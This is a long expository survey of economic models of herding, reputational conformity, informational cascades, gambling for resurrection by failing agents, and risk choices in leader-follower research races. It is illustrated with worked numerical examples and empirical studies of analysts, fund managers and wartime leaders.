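Suppose each manager also gets a private hint about whether he is talented, and the second manager's hint is encouraging. The hint gives him more confidence in a forecast that contradicts the first manager's, and he would like evaluators to know about it. If managers' errors are independent, he goes against her when the hint raises his estimate of his own talent from 0.5 to above about 0.55. If talented managers share errors, the hint has to raise it above about 0.67. When his estimate is between about 0.55 and 0.67, he copies her only because they would share the blame for a mistake.

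Managers with a discouraging hint about their own ability then have a reason to imitate the confident ones. Some of them contradict the first manager even though their companies would do better if they agreed with her, which Ottaviani and Sørensen call "antiherding". (Followers in a contest may avoid copying the leader for a different reason, because they can't overtake by doing the same thing.) Managers' private sense of their own ability can thus reduce copying, but it doesn't necessarily lead to good decisions.

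### Copying because others know more

People also copy one another when no one is evaluating them. A diner might choose a full restaurant over an empty one because the crowd may know something about the food. *Herd Behavior and Cascading in Capital Markets* (Hirshleifer and Teoh, 2001) defines an informational cascade as a situation in which someone has learned so much from watching others that his private information no longer affects his choice. The first models of this appeared in 1992, in separate papers by Abhijit Banerjee and by Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch.

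In a slightly changed version of the factory example, people decide one after another whether to build with their own money, and a good market brings a gain as large as the loss in a bad one. Each person has an independent forecast that is right 65% of the time and can see what everyone before them did. The first follows her forecast. The second follows his too, assuming that people rely on their own forecast when the evidence is balanced. If both build, a third person who forecasts a bad market builds anyway, because the two earlier forecasts of a good market outweigh her own. The fourth knows that the third would have built whatever her forecast, so he learns nothing from her decision and is in the same position she was, as is everyone after him.

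A thousand people can end up building because of just two forecasts. In this example they settle on the wrong choice about 22% of the time, whereas a hundred people who pooled their forecasts would be wrong about 0.1% of the time. Each person makes the best choice he can for himself, but he has no reason to consider that acting on his own forecast would also inform everyone behind him.

People in a cascade abandon it easily because they know how little evidence lies behind it. One public report that the market is bad, even if no more reliable than any single person's forecast, would bring someone whose own forecast is bad back to even odds and make him rely on that forecast again. Hirshleifer and Teoh list other things that can end a cascade, such as the arrival of someone with different tastes or unusually precise information. Seeing how earlier choices turned out can also help, but if everyone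 has chosen the first of two projects, only its results become public, and the second, which may be better, remains untested.

Scharfstein and Stein's second manager keeps copying the first long after someone copying in order to learn would have stopped. He has already taken account of everything she knew, and he copies her decision to build although he thinks the market is as likely to be bad as good. Suppose public reports of the same quality now start to arrive, all indicating a bad market. After three, he thinks the chance of a good market is about 13%, and he still prefers to build. He would hold back only if it fell below about 12%, which takes a fourth report.

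But that contrast depends on blame-sharing. Ottaviani and Sørensen point out that when forecasts are independent and of this simple kind, and gains equal losses, managers who decide in turn and care only about reputation make exactly the same choices as investors who decide in turn and care only about profit.

Concern for reputation can also make people reveal more. In the earlier factory example, the factory earns $6 million or loses $4 million, with even odds at the start and independent forecast errors. After the first manager builds, an owner in the second company would build whatever the forecast, since even a bad one leaves an expected profit of $1 million. A manager concerned for his reputation would be indifferent and might follow his forecast. If he did, his company would earn a little less on average, but the third company would learn something about his forecast that an owner's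 decision would have hidden. Ottaviani and Sørensen note in passing that an employee's self-interest may improve how information spreads in this way.

### Why an accurate benchmark favors the industry standard

Zwiebel tried to explain why most managers might turn down an innovation that is better than what everyone else is doing. In his model, managers know more about their own ability than the market does. The market judges them by their performance relative to others, and their pay drops abruptly if they do badly enough, as when a company dismisses them.

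Suppose each manager's result is the sum of her ability, some luck of her own, and a shock that affects everyone who makes the same choice. For example, if all supermarkets sell through large stores outside town, a rise in fuel prices hurts all of them. If her own luck has a variance of 1 and the shared shock has a variance of 3, the total variance is 4, so her results have a standard deviation of 2 around her ability.

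A manager can follow this industry standard or try an innovation, such as home delivery. The innovation has its own shock, also with a variance of 3, so its results are spread as widely as the standard's, but it earns 0.5 more on average. It is therefore more likely to reach any target the owners pick. Economists say it stochastically dominates the standard, which means that anyone who prefers more money to less should choose it, however much they dislike risk.

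The evaluator can measure a manager's ability more precisely if the manager follows the standard. Hundreds of managers do so, and their average result shows how large the shared shock was. Subtracting it removes 3 of the 4 units of variance, leaving a measurement of each manager's ability with a spread of 1. Nobody else has tried the innovation, so the evaluator has no average to subtract and the spread stays at 2. If home delivery does badly, she can't tell whether the idea was unlucky or the manager was poor. The innovation's extra 0.5 doesn't help the manager either, because an evaluator who knows that the innovation earns more will allow for it.

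Innovating therefore adds no risk for the owners but doubles the noise in the evaluator's measurement of the manager's ability. If the company dismisses anyone whose measured ability falls below a fixed bar, the threshold formula given earlier gives the chance of dismissal for three managers, who each know their own ability.

| Manager's true ability | Dismissed if she follows the standard | Dismissed if she innovates | Difference |
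|---|---|---|---|
| 4 above the bar | almost 0% | 2.3% | 2.3 points worse |
| 1 above the bar | 16% | 31% | 15 points worse |
| 1 below the bar | 84% | 69% | 15 points better |

Without a share of the innovation's higher profits, the most able manager and the middle one would both stay with the standard. But suppose each of the three receives a small share, worth as much to her as a 5% chance of keeping her job. The most able manager now innovates, because she is so far above the level required to keep her job that even a poor measurement will rarely put her below it. The middle manager still stays with the standard. The weakest would innovate with or without the profit share, because she would almost certainly lose her job if her ability were measured accurately.

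Zwiebel found this pattern in his model, where managers of very high and very low ability are more likely to adopt superior innovations than those of average ability. With the figures above, all managers whose ability is between about 0.3 and 3.3 above the bar follow the standard, and those about 1.4 above the bar are the most reluctant to depart from the standard. Companies seldom set a bar that half their managers fail, and few managers are so good that they have nothing to fear from it, so most could easily fall within that range and turn down the better method.

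The managers in the middle conform because they know that they are good enough, and conforming lets the evaluator see their ability most clearly. Holmström's timid manager had almost the opposite motive, since she avoided projects that would reveal her ability. Scharfstein and Stein's managers do not know how good they are, and copying a peer hides whatever their private forecasts might have shown.

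Innovating is unlikely to save the weakest managers' jobs. The manager who is 1 below the bar has a 69% chance of losing her job if she innovates, but she would still do it for the 31% chance of keeping it. Her willingness to gamble does no harm in Zwiebel's model because the innovation is good for the company. But like anyone below a bar, she would also accept an innovation that lost money on average, especially if the evaluator did not count its lower profits against her.

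### A market in place of a fixed bar

Real evaluators do not usually compare a raw measurement with a fixed bar. In Zwiebel's paper, the market infers each manager's ability from her relative performance. An evaluator who does this by Bayes' rule differs in two ways from one who uses a fixed bar.

First, such an evaluator gives less weight to noisy measurements and more to what he believed beforehand. Suppose his initial estimate puts every manager 1 above the bar, with a variance of 4. He then dismisses a manager on the standard only if her measured ability is at least 0.25 below the bar. He dismisses an innovator only if hers is at least 1 below, because her result may owe a lot to luck. For a manager whose true ability is 1 above the bar, innovating now raises the chance of dismissal from 11% to 16%, compared with 16% to 31% before. For a manager 1 below the bar, innovating lowers the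 chance of dismissal from 77% to 50%, a larger drop than before.

If the evaluator's initial estimate were 2 above the bar, the manager in the middle would lose nothing by innovating, and if it were higher still, innovating would be safer for her than conforming. As the first section noted, a manager with a good reputation can protect it by choosing a project whose result reveals little about her. The fixed bar is exactly right only when the evaluator's initial estimate is at the bar. Managers in the middle therefore conform when evaluators start with real doubts about them, and their incentive to conform weakens when evaluators already think well of everyone.

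Second, a sophisticated evaluator treats the choice to innovate as evidence of ability. If only the best and the worst managers innovate, an innovator is probably one or the other, and a moderately poor result will suggest that she is one of the worst. If a manager of average ability innovated, the evaluator would judge her as a member of this group, and an average result could harm her more than if she had followed the standard. How much more depends on how many managers of each kind there are and how much their results overlap.

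Because the disadvantage of innovating comes entirely from the lack of a benchmark, it shrinks as others adopt the innovation. In the earlier example of a manager who is 1 above the fixed bar, her chance of dismissal is 31% if she innovates alone. If five others adopt the same innovation, the evaluator can use their results to estimate how lucky it was, and her chance of dismissal falls to 22%, assuming managers' abilities have a variance of 4. With twenty others it is 18%, close to the 16% she would face on the old standard. She would now innovate for the same profit share that was too small to make her go first. An industry may therefore keep an inferior method for years and then change all at once, even if nobody has learned anything new about the alternative.

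Zwiebel also differs from Rasmusen, who predicts that caution rises steadily with a firm's success, in predicting that caution is greatest among managers of middling ability. They disagree most clearly about the top of the range, though the comparison is inexact because a successful firm does not always have an able manager.

Zwiebel's model can also fit the college football coaches described earlier. The bolder coaches, who were headed for promotion, resemble his most able managers. The more cautious ones were in danger of dismissal, but they may still have been far enough above the threshold for dismissal to resemble the managers of middling ability, who conform.

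### Looking for reputation in analysts' forecasts

Similar behavior alone is weak evidence for any of these theories. Devenow and Welch (1996) observed that if many investors are buying fashionable shares, they may have received the same information at the same time. Companies may build factories in the same year because demand rose for all of them. The problem is worse among people who know one another because, as Shue points out in *Executive Networks and Firm Policies*, information and beliefs travel through social networks. Shue cites a 2008 finding that fund managers have an advantage when they invest in firms run by people from their educational networks. Similarly, when AI developers match one another's safety commitments, it is hard to tell whether they share a fear of looking careless or an assessment of the danger.

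Hirshleifer and Teoh suggest looking at how good the decisions are as well as how similar they are. If everyone has access to the same good information, they will agree and be right, whereas the kinds of herding described here should produce agreement without much accuracy.

Stock analysts are convenient for such tests because they publish earnings forecasts that anyone can later check, and they can see one another's forecasts before issuing their own. *Unpacking the Conditions of Reputational Herding* (Yan, 2025) used analyst awards to study how a sudden improvement in reputation affects herding. It compared award winners with runners-up of similar ability, before and after the award, because famous analysts may be better forecasters than obscure ones and have less need to copy. In this difference-in-differences design, if the winners' herding changes more than the runners-up's, the difference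 is probably an effect of winning.

Yan's model predicts that people with a better reputation herd less, because they have more confidence in their private information and a mistake harms them less. The factory example shows both effects. If the second manager's reputation is 0.9 instead of 0.5 and his bad forecast conflicts with the first manager's good one, he thinks the market has only a 28% chance of being good, instead of 50%. Contradicting her lowers his reputation to an average of 0.82, a loss of 0.08, compared with a loss of 0.17 for a manager who starts at 0.5. In this simple version of the model, a second manager with either reputation still copies, since he gains nothing from the profits. If he had even a modest stake in them, the manager with the better reputation would be the first to stop copying.

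That prediction does not distinguish copying to protect a reputation from copying to learn, because a more confident analyst would copy less in either case. Yan's second prediction is more useful. When experts draw on much the same information, people who copy to protect a reputation should herd more, because a lone error looks worse when other able people would have seen the same evidence. Someone who copies to learn has less reason to follow the others, because he learns little more from five forecasts based on the same source than from one.

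Yan's dissertation, *Consequences of Winning*, contains an earlier version of the test and reports that analysts herded less after their reputations rose. In the published paper, Yan concludes that the results as a whole are consistent with reputational herding.

However, an award changes more than an analyst's reputation. In another part of the dissertation, Yan followed the careers of about 3,000 analysts on LinkedIn and found that winners were 30% to 40% more likely than non-winners to become entrepreneurs. Yan had expected awards to encourage this by raising both confidence and reputation. An analyst who is thinking about leaving may also worry less about what his employer thinks of his forecasts, which would reduce herding even if nobody's opinion of his skill had changed.

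*Do Professional Rankings Affect Analyst Behavior?* makes an even closer comparison, between analysts ranked third by the magazine *Institutional Investor*, the lowest place that earns the title of all-star, and those who just missed it. The two groups should be nearly equal in ability, so later differences between them probably come from the title. The new all-stars became more optimistic than the runners-up in their forecasts and recommendations. This complicates the interpretation of Yan's result, because analysts who become more optimistic may also move away from the consensus, which would look the same in their forecasts as a new willingness to disagree.

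If a good reputation protects people who disagree, those who have to prove themselves again should copy more. *Changes to the Work Environment and Analyst Herding Behavior* (2026) found strong herding in analysts' earnings forecasts after they changed employers. This would fit the reputational account, since a new employer may have a less settled opinion of them. But the study suggests that they may be responding to an unfamiliar workplace. Analysts who have lost their usual sources and colleagues have good reason to rely on others' forecasts. Changing employers had no significant overall effect on accuracy, which counts somewhat against wasteful herding. Analysts who disregarded good information should have become less accurate, while sensible use of their peers' knowledge might have maintained or improved their accuracy. However, a mixture of the two motives could also produce this result.

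Analysts also agree more closely about companies that are hard to understand. Hirshleifer and Teoh cite a study from 2000 that found more apparent herding in forecasts for diversified firms, which are harder to analyze. They also cite testimony to the US House of Representatives in December 2001, after the energy company Enron collapsed, that forecasts tend to be unusually close together when analysts can't make sense of a company's accounts. Both theories can explain this, because an analyst with a weak private opinion has little to lose by ignoring it, whatever his motive for copying.

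None of these studies tests the most distinctive part of Zwiebel's model. Yan's award winners resemble the most able managers in that model, who can risk deviating, but their behavior is equally consistent with a simple rule that people conform less as their reputation rises. Separating the two explanations would require looking at the analysts with the worst reputations. Under the simple rule, they should stay closest to the consensus, whereas in Zwiebel's model, those who know they would lose their jobs if they were compared accurately with their peers should be among the furthest from it.

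## The 1990s to 2015: why those about to lose their position take long shots

Zwiebel's weakest managers take harmless gambles, but economists had recently watched American savings banks take very expensive ones. These banks had lent homebuyers money at fixed rates for decades. When interest rates rose sharply around 1980, the banks had to pay depositors more than they earned on the old loans, and many became insolvent or nearly so. Regulators let many of them stay open, and some of these banks put depositors' money into speculative property and other risky ventures.

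Suppose a savings bank owes its depositors $100 million and has loans worth $98 million. If the owners do nothing, the bank will fail and they will get nothing. They could sell the loans and finance a property development that has a 20% chance of being worth $120 million and an 80% chance of being worth $80 million. The development is worth only $88 million on average, but the owners keep $20 million if it succeeds and lose nothing more if it fails, so the gamble is worth $4 million to them. The government's deposit insurer would lose $2 million if it closed the bank at once, but would lose an average of $16 million if the owners gambled. The depositors have no reason to object, because the insurer will repay them either way.

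This is the original form of gambling for resurrection, and it depends on limited liability, which means the owners are not personally liable for the bank's debts. In the 1990s, political scientists applied the idea to leaders who had nothing at stake except their position.

### Why leaders prolong losing wars

*Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection* (Downs and Rocke, 1994) models a head of state who knows more than the citizens about whether a foreign intervention is wise. The citizens want to deter leaders who are too eager to fight or too passive. Since they can't tell whether a war was a good idea when it began, they decide whether to keep the leader based on how it turned out.

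Suppose staying in office is worth 1 to a leader, and an aggressive leader gets a further 0.3 from fighting a war, whatever the result. If citizens never removed anyone, he would start every war he could. If they remove leaders who lose, he starts a war only when his chance of losing is below 30%, so the threat of removal prevents the most reckless wars.

Suppose he starts a war with an 80% chance of victory, but it goes badly and his chance falls to 10%. Making peace would cost the country $10 billion. Fighting on brings a 10% chance of a victory worth $20 billion and a 90% chance of a defeat costing $40 billion, an average loss of $34 billion. Citizens who knew these odds would end the war. The leader fights on because they will remove him if he makes peace, and losing would bring him no further punishment.

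Downs and Rocke call the effect paradoxical, because the rule that deters reckless wars also prolongs losing ones. The citizens could end a losing war sooner by promising to keep any leader who makes peace, but an aggressive leader could then start wars freely and abandon those that went badly. The rule also removes some leaders who made the right decision, since a fifth of those who fight a war with an 80% chance of success will lose the war and then their office.

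This can happen even when citizens are well informed. In the model in *Risky but Rational* (Goemans and Fey, 2008), everyone knows how the war is going and how risky each option is. The leader cares only about staying in power, which requires the support of a majority of the people who can remove him. The better the war turns out, the more likely each of them is to support him.

If there are 200 such people and the likely peace settlement gives each a 45% chance of supporting him, he has about an 8% chance of a majority. A risky offensive might raise each person's chance to 55% or lower it to 35%, with equal probability. His average support stays the same, but his chance of keeping power rises to about 46%. A leader who starts at 55% has the opposite incentive, because he has a 92% chance of surviving if he settles and only 54% if he takes a gamble that moves his support ten points up or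 down. Goemans and Fey's own approximation overstates the randomness in the vote, so it gives smaller changes in the same directions. Knowing this doesn't help the leader's supporters, because they can't commit to keeping someone who has done badly.

Goemans and Fey apply the model to Germany in the winter of 1916–17. Germany's political leaders were desperate for a "sufficient peace", and they launched unrestricted submarine warfare although they knew it would probably bring the United States into the war. Britain's leaders understood the danger from the submarines but would not offer terms that might have made the gamble unnecessary. Both sides understood the risk so well that hidden information is not a convincing explanation. However, the German naval staff had promised that submarines would force Britain to make peace within months. Leaders who believed this may have thought the gamble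 was good for Germany as well as for themselves.

### Limited liability and a dismissal threshold

The savings bank's owners and the wartime leader both gamble because further losses would leave them no worse off, but they want different things. Suppose a salaried manager runs the bank and keeps her job as long as it is solvent. When the bank has $98 million and owes $100 million, she also wants to finance the property development, since it gives her a 20% chance of keeping her job.

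The manager and the owners disagree once the bank is solvent. If it has $105 million, the owners' stake is worth $5 million. An even bet that leaves the bank with either $125 million or $85 million would raise the average value of their stake to $12.5 million, because they get all of the gain but bear only part of the loss. The manager would refuse the bet because it would give her a 50% chance of losing a job that is otherwise safe. Limited liability can make people want risk both above and below the solvency threshold, whereas the threat of dismissal for falling below it makes them want risk only when they are already below.

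The manager and the owners also prefer different gambles. Suppose the insolvent bank has another option, with a 60% chance of ending up with $101 million and a 40% chance of $80 million. This option gives the manager a much better chance of keeping her job than the property development. But it is worth only $0.6 million to the owners, who prefer the development's small chance of a large gain.

Making the owners pay the bank's debts would stop them from gambling, because they would then expect to lose $12 million from the development but only $2 million from closing the bank. The manager would still have a reason to gamble, because the manager's job is at risk whoever pays. The two motives overlap most when the bank is already insolvent and the person running it also owns it.

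### How much an agent below the bar will waste

The threshold formula from the first section shows how costly these gambles can become. Say a manager will lose her job unless her division meets its profit target. She expects to miss it by $2 million, and the spread of likely results is $1 million, so she has a 2.3% chance of keeping her job. If she takes a gamble that costs $1 million on average but widens the spread to $4 million, she expects to miss the target by $3 million. That shortfall is only three quarters of the new spread, so her chance rises to 23%.

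She would accept a much worse gamble than this. If d is her expected shortfall, s the present spread and s′ the wider one, she gains from any gamble that satisfies

average cost of the gamble < d(s′/s − 1).

With her figures the limit is $6 million, three times the amount by which she expects to miss the target.

The company pays for nearly all of this. If the job is worth $1 million to her, the gamble is worth about $0.2 million to her and costs the company $1 million on average. When she gambles and fails, she misses the target by an average of $4.6 million, compared with $2.1 million when she misses it without gambling.

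If nobody has dismissed her yet, she is now in a worse position than when she began, and the gamble that first gave her a 23% chance would now give her only about 8%. To get back to 23%, she needs a larger gamble. The table covers three failures, assuming that each gamble loses a quarter of its spread on average, as the first did, and that each failure is of average size.

| Attempt | Shortfall before | Spread needed for a 23% chance | Average cost | Shortfall after failing |
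|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $2 million | $4 million | $1 million | $4.6 million |
| Second | $4.6 million | $9.1 million | $2.3 million | $10.4 million |
| Third | $10.4 million | $20.8 million | $5.2 million | $23.7 million |

Every failure more than doubles the shortfall, and the next gamble has to grow in proportion. Yet a manager who can try three times has a 54% chance of reaching the target. A board that checked only whether its managers recovered would find that most of these gamblers had succeeded, and might conclude that they had good judgment.

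### Fund managers and the end of the year

Mutual fund companies usually charge a percentage of the money they manage, so they profit from attracting new investors even if the existing ones gain nothing. In *Risk Taking by Mutual Funds as a Response to Incentives* (1995; journal version 1997), Chevalier and Ellison studied how investors' money followed performance in American stock funds from 1982 to 1992. They found that a fund could attract more money by taking either more or less risk late in the year, depending on how it had performed so far. They then compared the funds' shareholdings in September and December and found that riskiness had changed in line with these incentives.

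To take invented figures, a fund on course to match the market might expect to attract $10 million. If it beat the market by ten points it would attract $50 million, and if it trailed by ten points it would lose $5 million. An even bet between those two results would bring in $22.5 million on average, although it would not raise the investors' average return. A fund that was already far ahead might gain little from a further rise and have more to lose from a fall, so it would do better to reduce its risk. The motive in both cases is the convex payoff described in the first section, not the threat of dismissal or bankruptcy, though at certain points of the year the result can look much like a gamble for resurrection.

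Later evidence suggests that the behavior did not last. *Compensation incentives and risk taking behavior* examined similar funds from 1976 to 1993 and found that losing managers took extra risk in the early years but not in the later ones. *Changes in Mutual Fund Flows and Managerial Incentives* found that poor performers took more risk towards the end of the year before 2000 but not afterwards. The two studies differ on when the extra risk-taking stopped, but the second also found that funds shifted their risk less when the relationship between performance and new money became less convex, as would be expected if managers were taking risks to attract new money.

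### Faking skill with hidden risk

Hedge fund managers have subtler ways to gamble than changing a fund's riskiness in December. *Rewarding Trading Skills without Inducing Gambling* (Makarov and Plantin, 2015) models managers who can secretly choose any gamble they like. Investors judge these managers by their alpha, the return they earn beyond fair compensation for risk. A manager who has run out of good ideas can fake alpha by selling what amounts to disaster insurance. She collects a small premium in most years and suffers an enormous loss in a rare bad one.

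A strategy that adds 2% to a fund's return in 95% of years and loses 45% in the other 5% loses 0.35% a year on average. Yet a manager with no skill has a 77% chance of using it for five years without a bad result. Hidden exposure to rare, large losses is called tail risk.

Tail risk looks like the opposite of a long shot, which usually fails, but it can serve the same purpose. Take the manager who is $2 million below her target and let her bet at fair odds. If she can lose at most L, her best possible chance of making up a shortfall of d is

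L/(L + d).

If she can risk only $0.5 million, she has at best a 20% chance of winning the $2 million she needs. If she can secretly risk $18 million, she can raise that chance to 90%, with a 10% chance of losing the $18 million. People take long shots when they have little left to stake. Someone who can stake plenty of other people's money can instead choose a probable small gain with a small chance of ruin, and her record will usually look excellent.

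In a simplified version of their model, Makarov and Plantin found that managers choose hidden tail risk even when they could take any other kind of gamble. The managers add some noise to the returns so that investors can't identify the trade. The temptation is stronger when skilled managers earn so much for the risk they take that investors draw strong conclusions from good results, when a good reputation brings in much more money that the manager can invest profitably, and when the manager is impatient, since she can fool investors only for a while. The model predicts that "fallen star" managers, who showed great promise and then disappointed, are especially likely to gamble.

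Hedge funds commonly try to discourage this with a high-water mark, which means the manager earns a performance fee only when the fund rises above its previous peak. Makarov and Plantin found that a high-water mark works if investors don't add or withdraw money in response to results. It generally fails if they do, because a faked success brings in more money on which the manager can earn fees.

Makarov and Plantin propose postponing the manager's pay and adjusting the payment dates according to her cumulative performance. Over a long enough period, the disasters occur and investors learn how skilled she is, so she gains nothing by misleading them for a few years. The promised payment must always be worth at least as much as she could earn elsewhere, or she would demand a new contract. They compare this to the proposals after the 2008 financial crisis to defer bankers' bonuses and claw them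 back if profits later disappeared.

The wait may have to be very long, because an unskilled manager using the strategy above has a 60% chance of a perfect record after ten years and a 36% chance after twenty. Deferred pay also matters less to someone who expects to lose her job next month, unless she can still collect it after she leaves.

Di Maggio (2015), in *Fake Alphas, Tail Risk and Reputation Traps*, found that the managers with the best reputations exploit investors most, by charging more and exposing them to hidden tail risk, while managers with middling reputations work to improve their results. Those with the worst reputations are trapped, because investors won't give them any money and they can't prove themselves without it. They can't gamble for resurrection either, since people about to lose their position can do so only while others leave them in control. The savings banks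 could gamble because regulators left them open, and the losing wartime leader could because he still commanded the army.

### When fear of dismissal makes people cautious

Fear of losing a position can also have the opposite effect, even among mutual fund managers. Chevalier and Ellison's *Career Concerns of Mutual Fund Managers* (1999) tracked 453 managers who ran American stock funds between 1992 and 1994. It counted a manager as terminated if he left his fund and then either stopped managing funds or ended up managing less money. By this definition, 15.5% of managers were terminated in an average year, although some may have left by choice.

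Poor results put younger managers at greater risk of losing their positions. A manager of average age, about 44, who did ten percentage points worse than the average manager was about 7 percentage points more likely to lose his position. For a manager ten years younger, the increase was 14 points.

Trailing the market hurt young managers' job security more than beating it helped. Among managers under 45, the chance of termination rose by 1.72 percentage points for each point by which they trailed the market, after adjusting for risk, and fell by only 0.32 points for each point by which they beat it. Suppose a young manager who expects to match the market makes an even bet that will move his return five points up or down. Losing adds 8.6 points to his chance of termination and winning removes only 1.6, so on average the bet raises that chance by 3.5 points. For older managers, the two effects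 were not significantly different, so they had no comparable reason to avoid the bet. Younger managers did take less of the risk that comes from departing from the market.

They also chose more conventional portfolios, again with good reason. Chevalier and Ellison estimated that a 35-year-old who trailed the market was 4.5 percentage points more likely to lose his position if he held an unusual mix of industries than if he did equally badly with an ordinary one. If he beat the market, the estimated risk was still 2 points higher with an unusual mix, although that difference could be due to chance.

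This evidence does not contradict gambling for resurrection, because most of these managers, perhaps like the football coaches, were still likely to keep their jobs. Trailing the market by ten points added about 17 percentage points to a young manager's risk of losing his job, which averaged 15.5%. A fund company may therefore want more investment risk to attract investors while its manager wants less to protect his job.

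Asano (2016), in *Managerial Reputation, Risk-Taking, and Imperfect Capital Markets*, derives both kinds of behavior from a single model. A manager chooses between a gamble, a safe project and a moderately risky one, which earns the most on average. Neither the manager nor the investors know how talented he is, but talent matters most in the gamble, so succeeding at it impresses investors more than succeeding at the moderate project. Next year he will need a minimum amount of money to stay in business.

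His choice depends on whether he could survive a failure. Where the law protects investors well, they will lend him enough to continue even if he fails, because he could not easily divert their money for his own benefit. He then takes the gamble, hoping that a success will bring in much more. Where the law protects investors badly, a failure would leave him without enough money to continue, so he chooses the safe project. He does not choose the project that earns the most in either case. Asano cites evidence that American funds and companies take more risk, and that companies in countries with weak protection are more conservative, but such countries differ in many other ways that could explain this.

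### What decides between gambling and caution

*Managerial Career Concerns and Risk Management* (Wang, Zhang and Nam, 2008) studied managers with a range of reputations. In its model, a corporate raider takes over companies whose managers seem poor and dismisses those managers. A manager knows her own ability and can secretly hedge, which makes the company's results steadier, or speculate, which makes them more variable. The threshold formula shows what each choice does for three managers whose results normally have a spread of 2.

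| Manager's expected result | Keeps her job if she hedges (spread 1) | Keeps her job if she does neither (spread 2) | Keeps her job if she speculates (spread 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 below the bar | 2% | 16% | 31% |
| 2 above the bar | 98% | 84% | 69% |
| 8 above the bar | almost 100% | almost 100% | 98% |

Wang and colleagues find the same pattern in their fuller model, where shareholders and the raider expect this behaviour and allow for it. Managers who start with a low reputation speculate early in their careers, because only very good results can save them. Those with a middling reputation hedge. The most reputable managers do neither at first, because they face little of the danger that hedging protects against. If they do badly early on, their reputation falls and they may begin to hedge.

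These managers can act on their incentives because nobody sees them hedging or speculating. When an evaluator can see the risk, he may punish the decision itself, as fund companies seem to have done with young managers who chose unusual portfolios. But this deters only people who still expect to keep their position. Goemans and Fey's leader gambles even though those who could remove him can see it, because they would remove him anyway if he settled. An evaluator can stop someone like that only by taking control away before the gamble, as a regulator does by closing an insolvent bank.

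In Wang and colleagues' model, managers late in their careers no longer have a self-interested reason to speculate, because they have less future income to lose. Many of the bad managers have also lost their jobs by then, which improves the reputations of those who remain.

Having more time before the evaluator's decision can make a long shot less attractive. Suppose a manager is 2 units below the bar today but improves by half a unit a month through ordinary work. If the board decides in six months, she expects to be 1 unit above the bar by then and should avoid risk. If it decides next month, she expects to be 1.5 units below, and a long shot is her best chance of staying.

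## 2000 to 2024: contests in which leaders play safe and followers gamble

A savings bank or a wartime leader has to meet a fixed standard. In a race for a patent or a market, a competitor has to beat a rival whose position also changes and who can choose her own risks. A follower therefore has to consider which risks the leader is taking as well as how much risk to take himself, because a gamble that they both win or lose together can't change the gap between them.

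### Why a follower avoids the leader's path

In *Increasing Dominance With No Efficiency Effect*, Cabral (2000) modeled two firms that have fixed research budgets and decide only what to work on. In his example, two laboratories looking for a better superconductor each choose a type of ceramic. Whether a ceramic works depends on the material, not the laboratory, so the laboratories succeed or fail together if they choose the same one. Their results are independent if they choose different ones.

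Suppose path A moves a firm one step forward 60% of the time and path B does so 40% of the time. The leader is one step ahead and takes A. The follower would also make the most progress on A, but both firms would then move forward at the same times, so the follower would stay one step behind for as long as it copied the leader. The table shows what happens if the follower takes B.

| Result | Chance | Gap afterwards |
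|---|---|---|
| Only the follower succeeds | 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% | 0 |
| Both succeed or both fail | 24% + 24% = 48% | 1 |
| Only the leader succeeds | 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% | 2 |

The average gap widens from 1 to 1.2, and he is 2.25 times as likely to fall further behind as to catch up (0.36 against 0.16). He should still take B if he would gain more than 2.25 times as much by drawing level as he would lose by falling another step back. In the last round of a contest with a single prize, he loses nothing by falling further back, so he takes B.

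A leader who expects this will switch to B too, which guarantees that she keeps her lead. But if the follower expects her to take B, he should take A, which would let him catch up 36% of the time. The firms are playing a version of matching pennies, a game in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ, so each firm should avoid being predictable. If this is the last round and level firms share the prize, the leader does best to take A 69% of the time and the follower 31% of the time. He then has an 11% chance of catching up, and the average gap grows to about 1.08.

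In most earlier economic explanations of why leaders pull away, two firms earn more in total when one dominates. The leader therefore gains more by extending its lead than the follower loses by falling back, so the leader tries harder. Cabral ruled this out by holding the firms' effort and total profits fixed. In his model, the leader pulls away because the follower more often takes the worse path, which is its only chance of catching up.

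Cabral proved this for an endless race in which the leader is so far ahead that another step would not raise her present profit, and in which path A is only slightly better than path B. If A is much better, both firms take it. When A succeeds 90% of the time and B 10%, for example, a follower on B would draw level with a leader on A 1% of the time and fall further behind 81% of the time. The gap can shrink on average when firms care mostly about present profits and those profits rise ever more steeply with the lead, because the leader then gambles.

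The number of competitors matters too. In a race between two sailing boats, the leader "covers" the follower by taking the same course, so that both get the same wind. A leader can't cover several boats that have gone different ways, and Cabral suspected that research races with more than two firms would be similarly complicated. These competitors are concerned only with one another, whereas Zwiebel's managers conform because of what an evaluator will conclude about them.

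### Why the leader has more to lose

Suppose two firms compete for $100 million of profit a month. The leader gets all of it, and the firms share it equally when they are level. Each research path succeeds half the time, so the firms choose between them at random. Each month's profit is worth about 0.6% less to them than the previous month's. The table shows the average monthly profit a firm can expect over the whole future from each position.

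| Position | Profit this month | Expected average | Gain from a step forward | Loss from a step back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two steps ahead | $100 million | $68 million | $6.4 million | $8 million |
| One step ahead | $100 million | $60 million | $8 million | $10 million |
| Level | $50 million | $50 million | $10 million | $10 million |
| One step behind | nothing | $40 million | $10 million | $8 million |
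| Two steps behind | nothing | $32 million | $8 million | $6.4 million |

The leader already earns as much as she ever can, and she may lose her lead. As Cabral puts it, things can only get worse for her and can only get better for the follower. Her payoff from the lead is therefore concave, and she dislikes an even bet on the size of the gap. His payoff is convex, so he welcomes one. Cabral's equation for two equally good paths gives the exact relationship:

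v(s) − ½[v(s − 1) + v(s + 1)] = (1 − δ)/(2φδ) × (p(s) − v(s)).

Here s is the firm's lead, p(s) is its present profit and v(s) is the average profit it expects. The value of next month's profit relative to this month's is δ, and φ is the chance that the gap widens in a given month, which is also the chance that it narrows. The left side is the firm's average loss from an even bet that would move it one step forward or back. It is positive whenever the firm earns more now than it expects to earn on average. The firm one step ahead would lose an average of $1 million a month from the bet, and the firm one step behind would gain the same amount.

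These stakes also show why Cabral needed the two paths to have similar chances of success. The firm one step behind would gain only 1.25 times as much by drawing level as it would lose by falling another step back. That ratio would have to be 2.25 for the firm to leave a 60% path for a 40% one. If the stakes stayed the same, it would switch only if the alternative succeeded at least 55% of the time. A follower with a long race ahead therefore accepts only slightly worse odds in order to be different.

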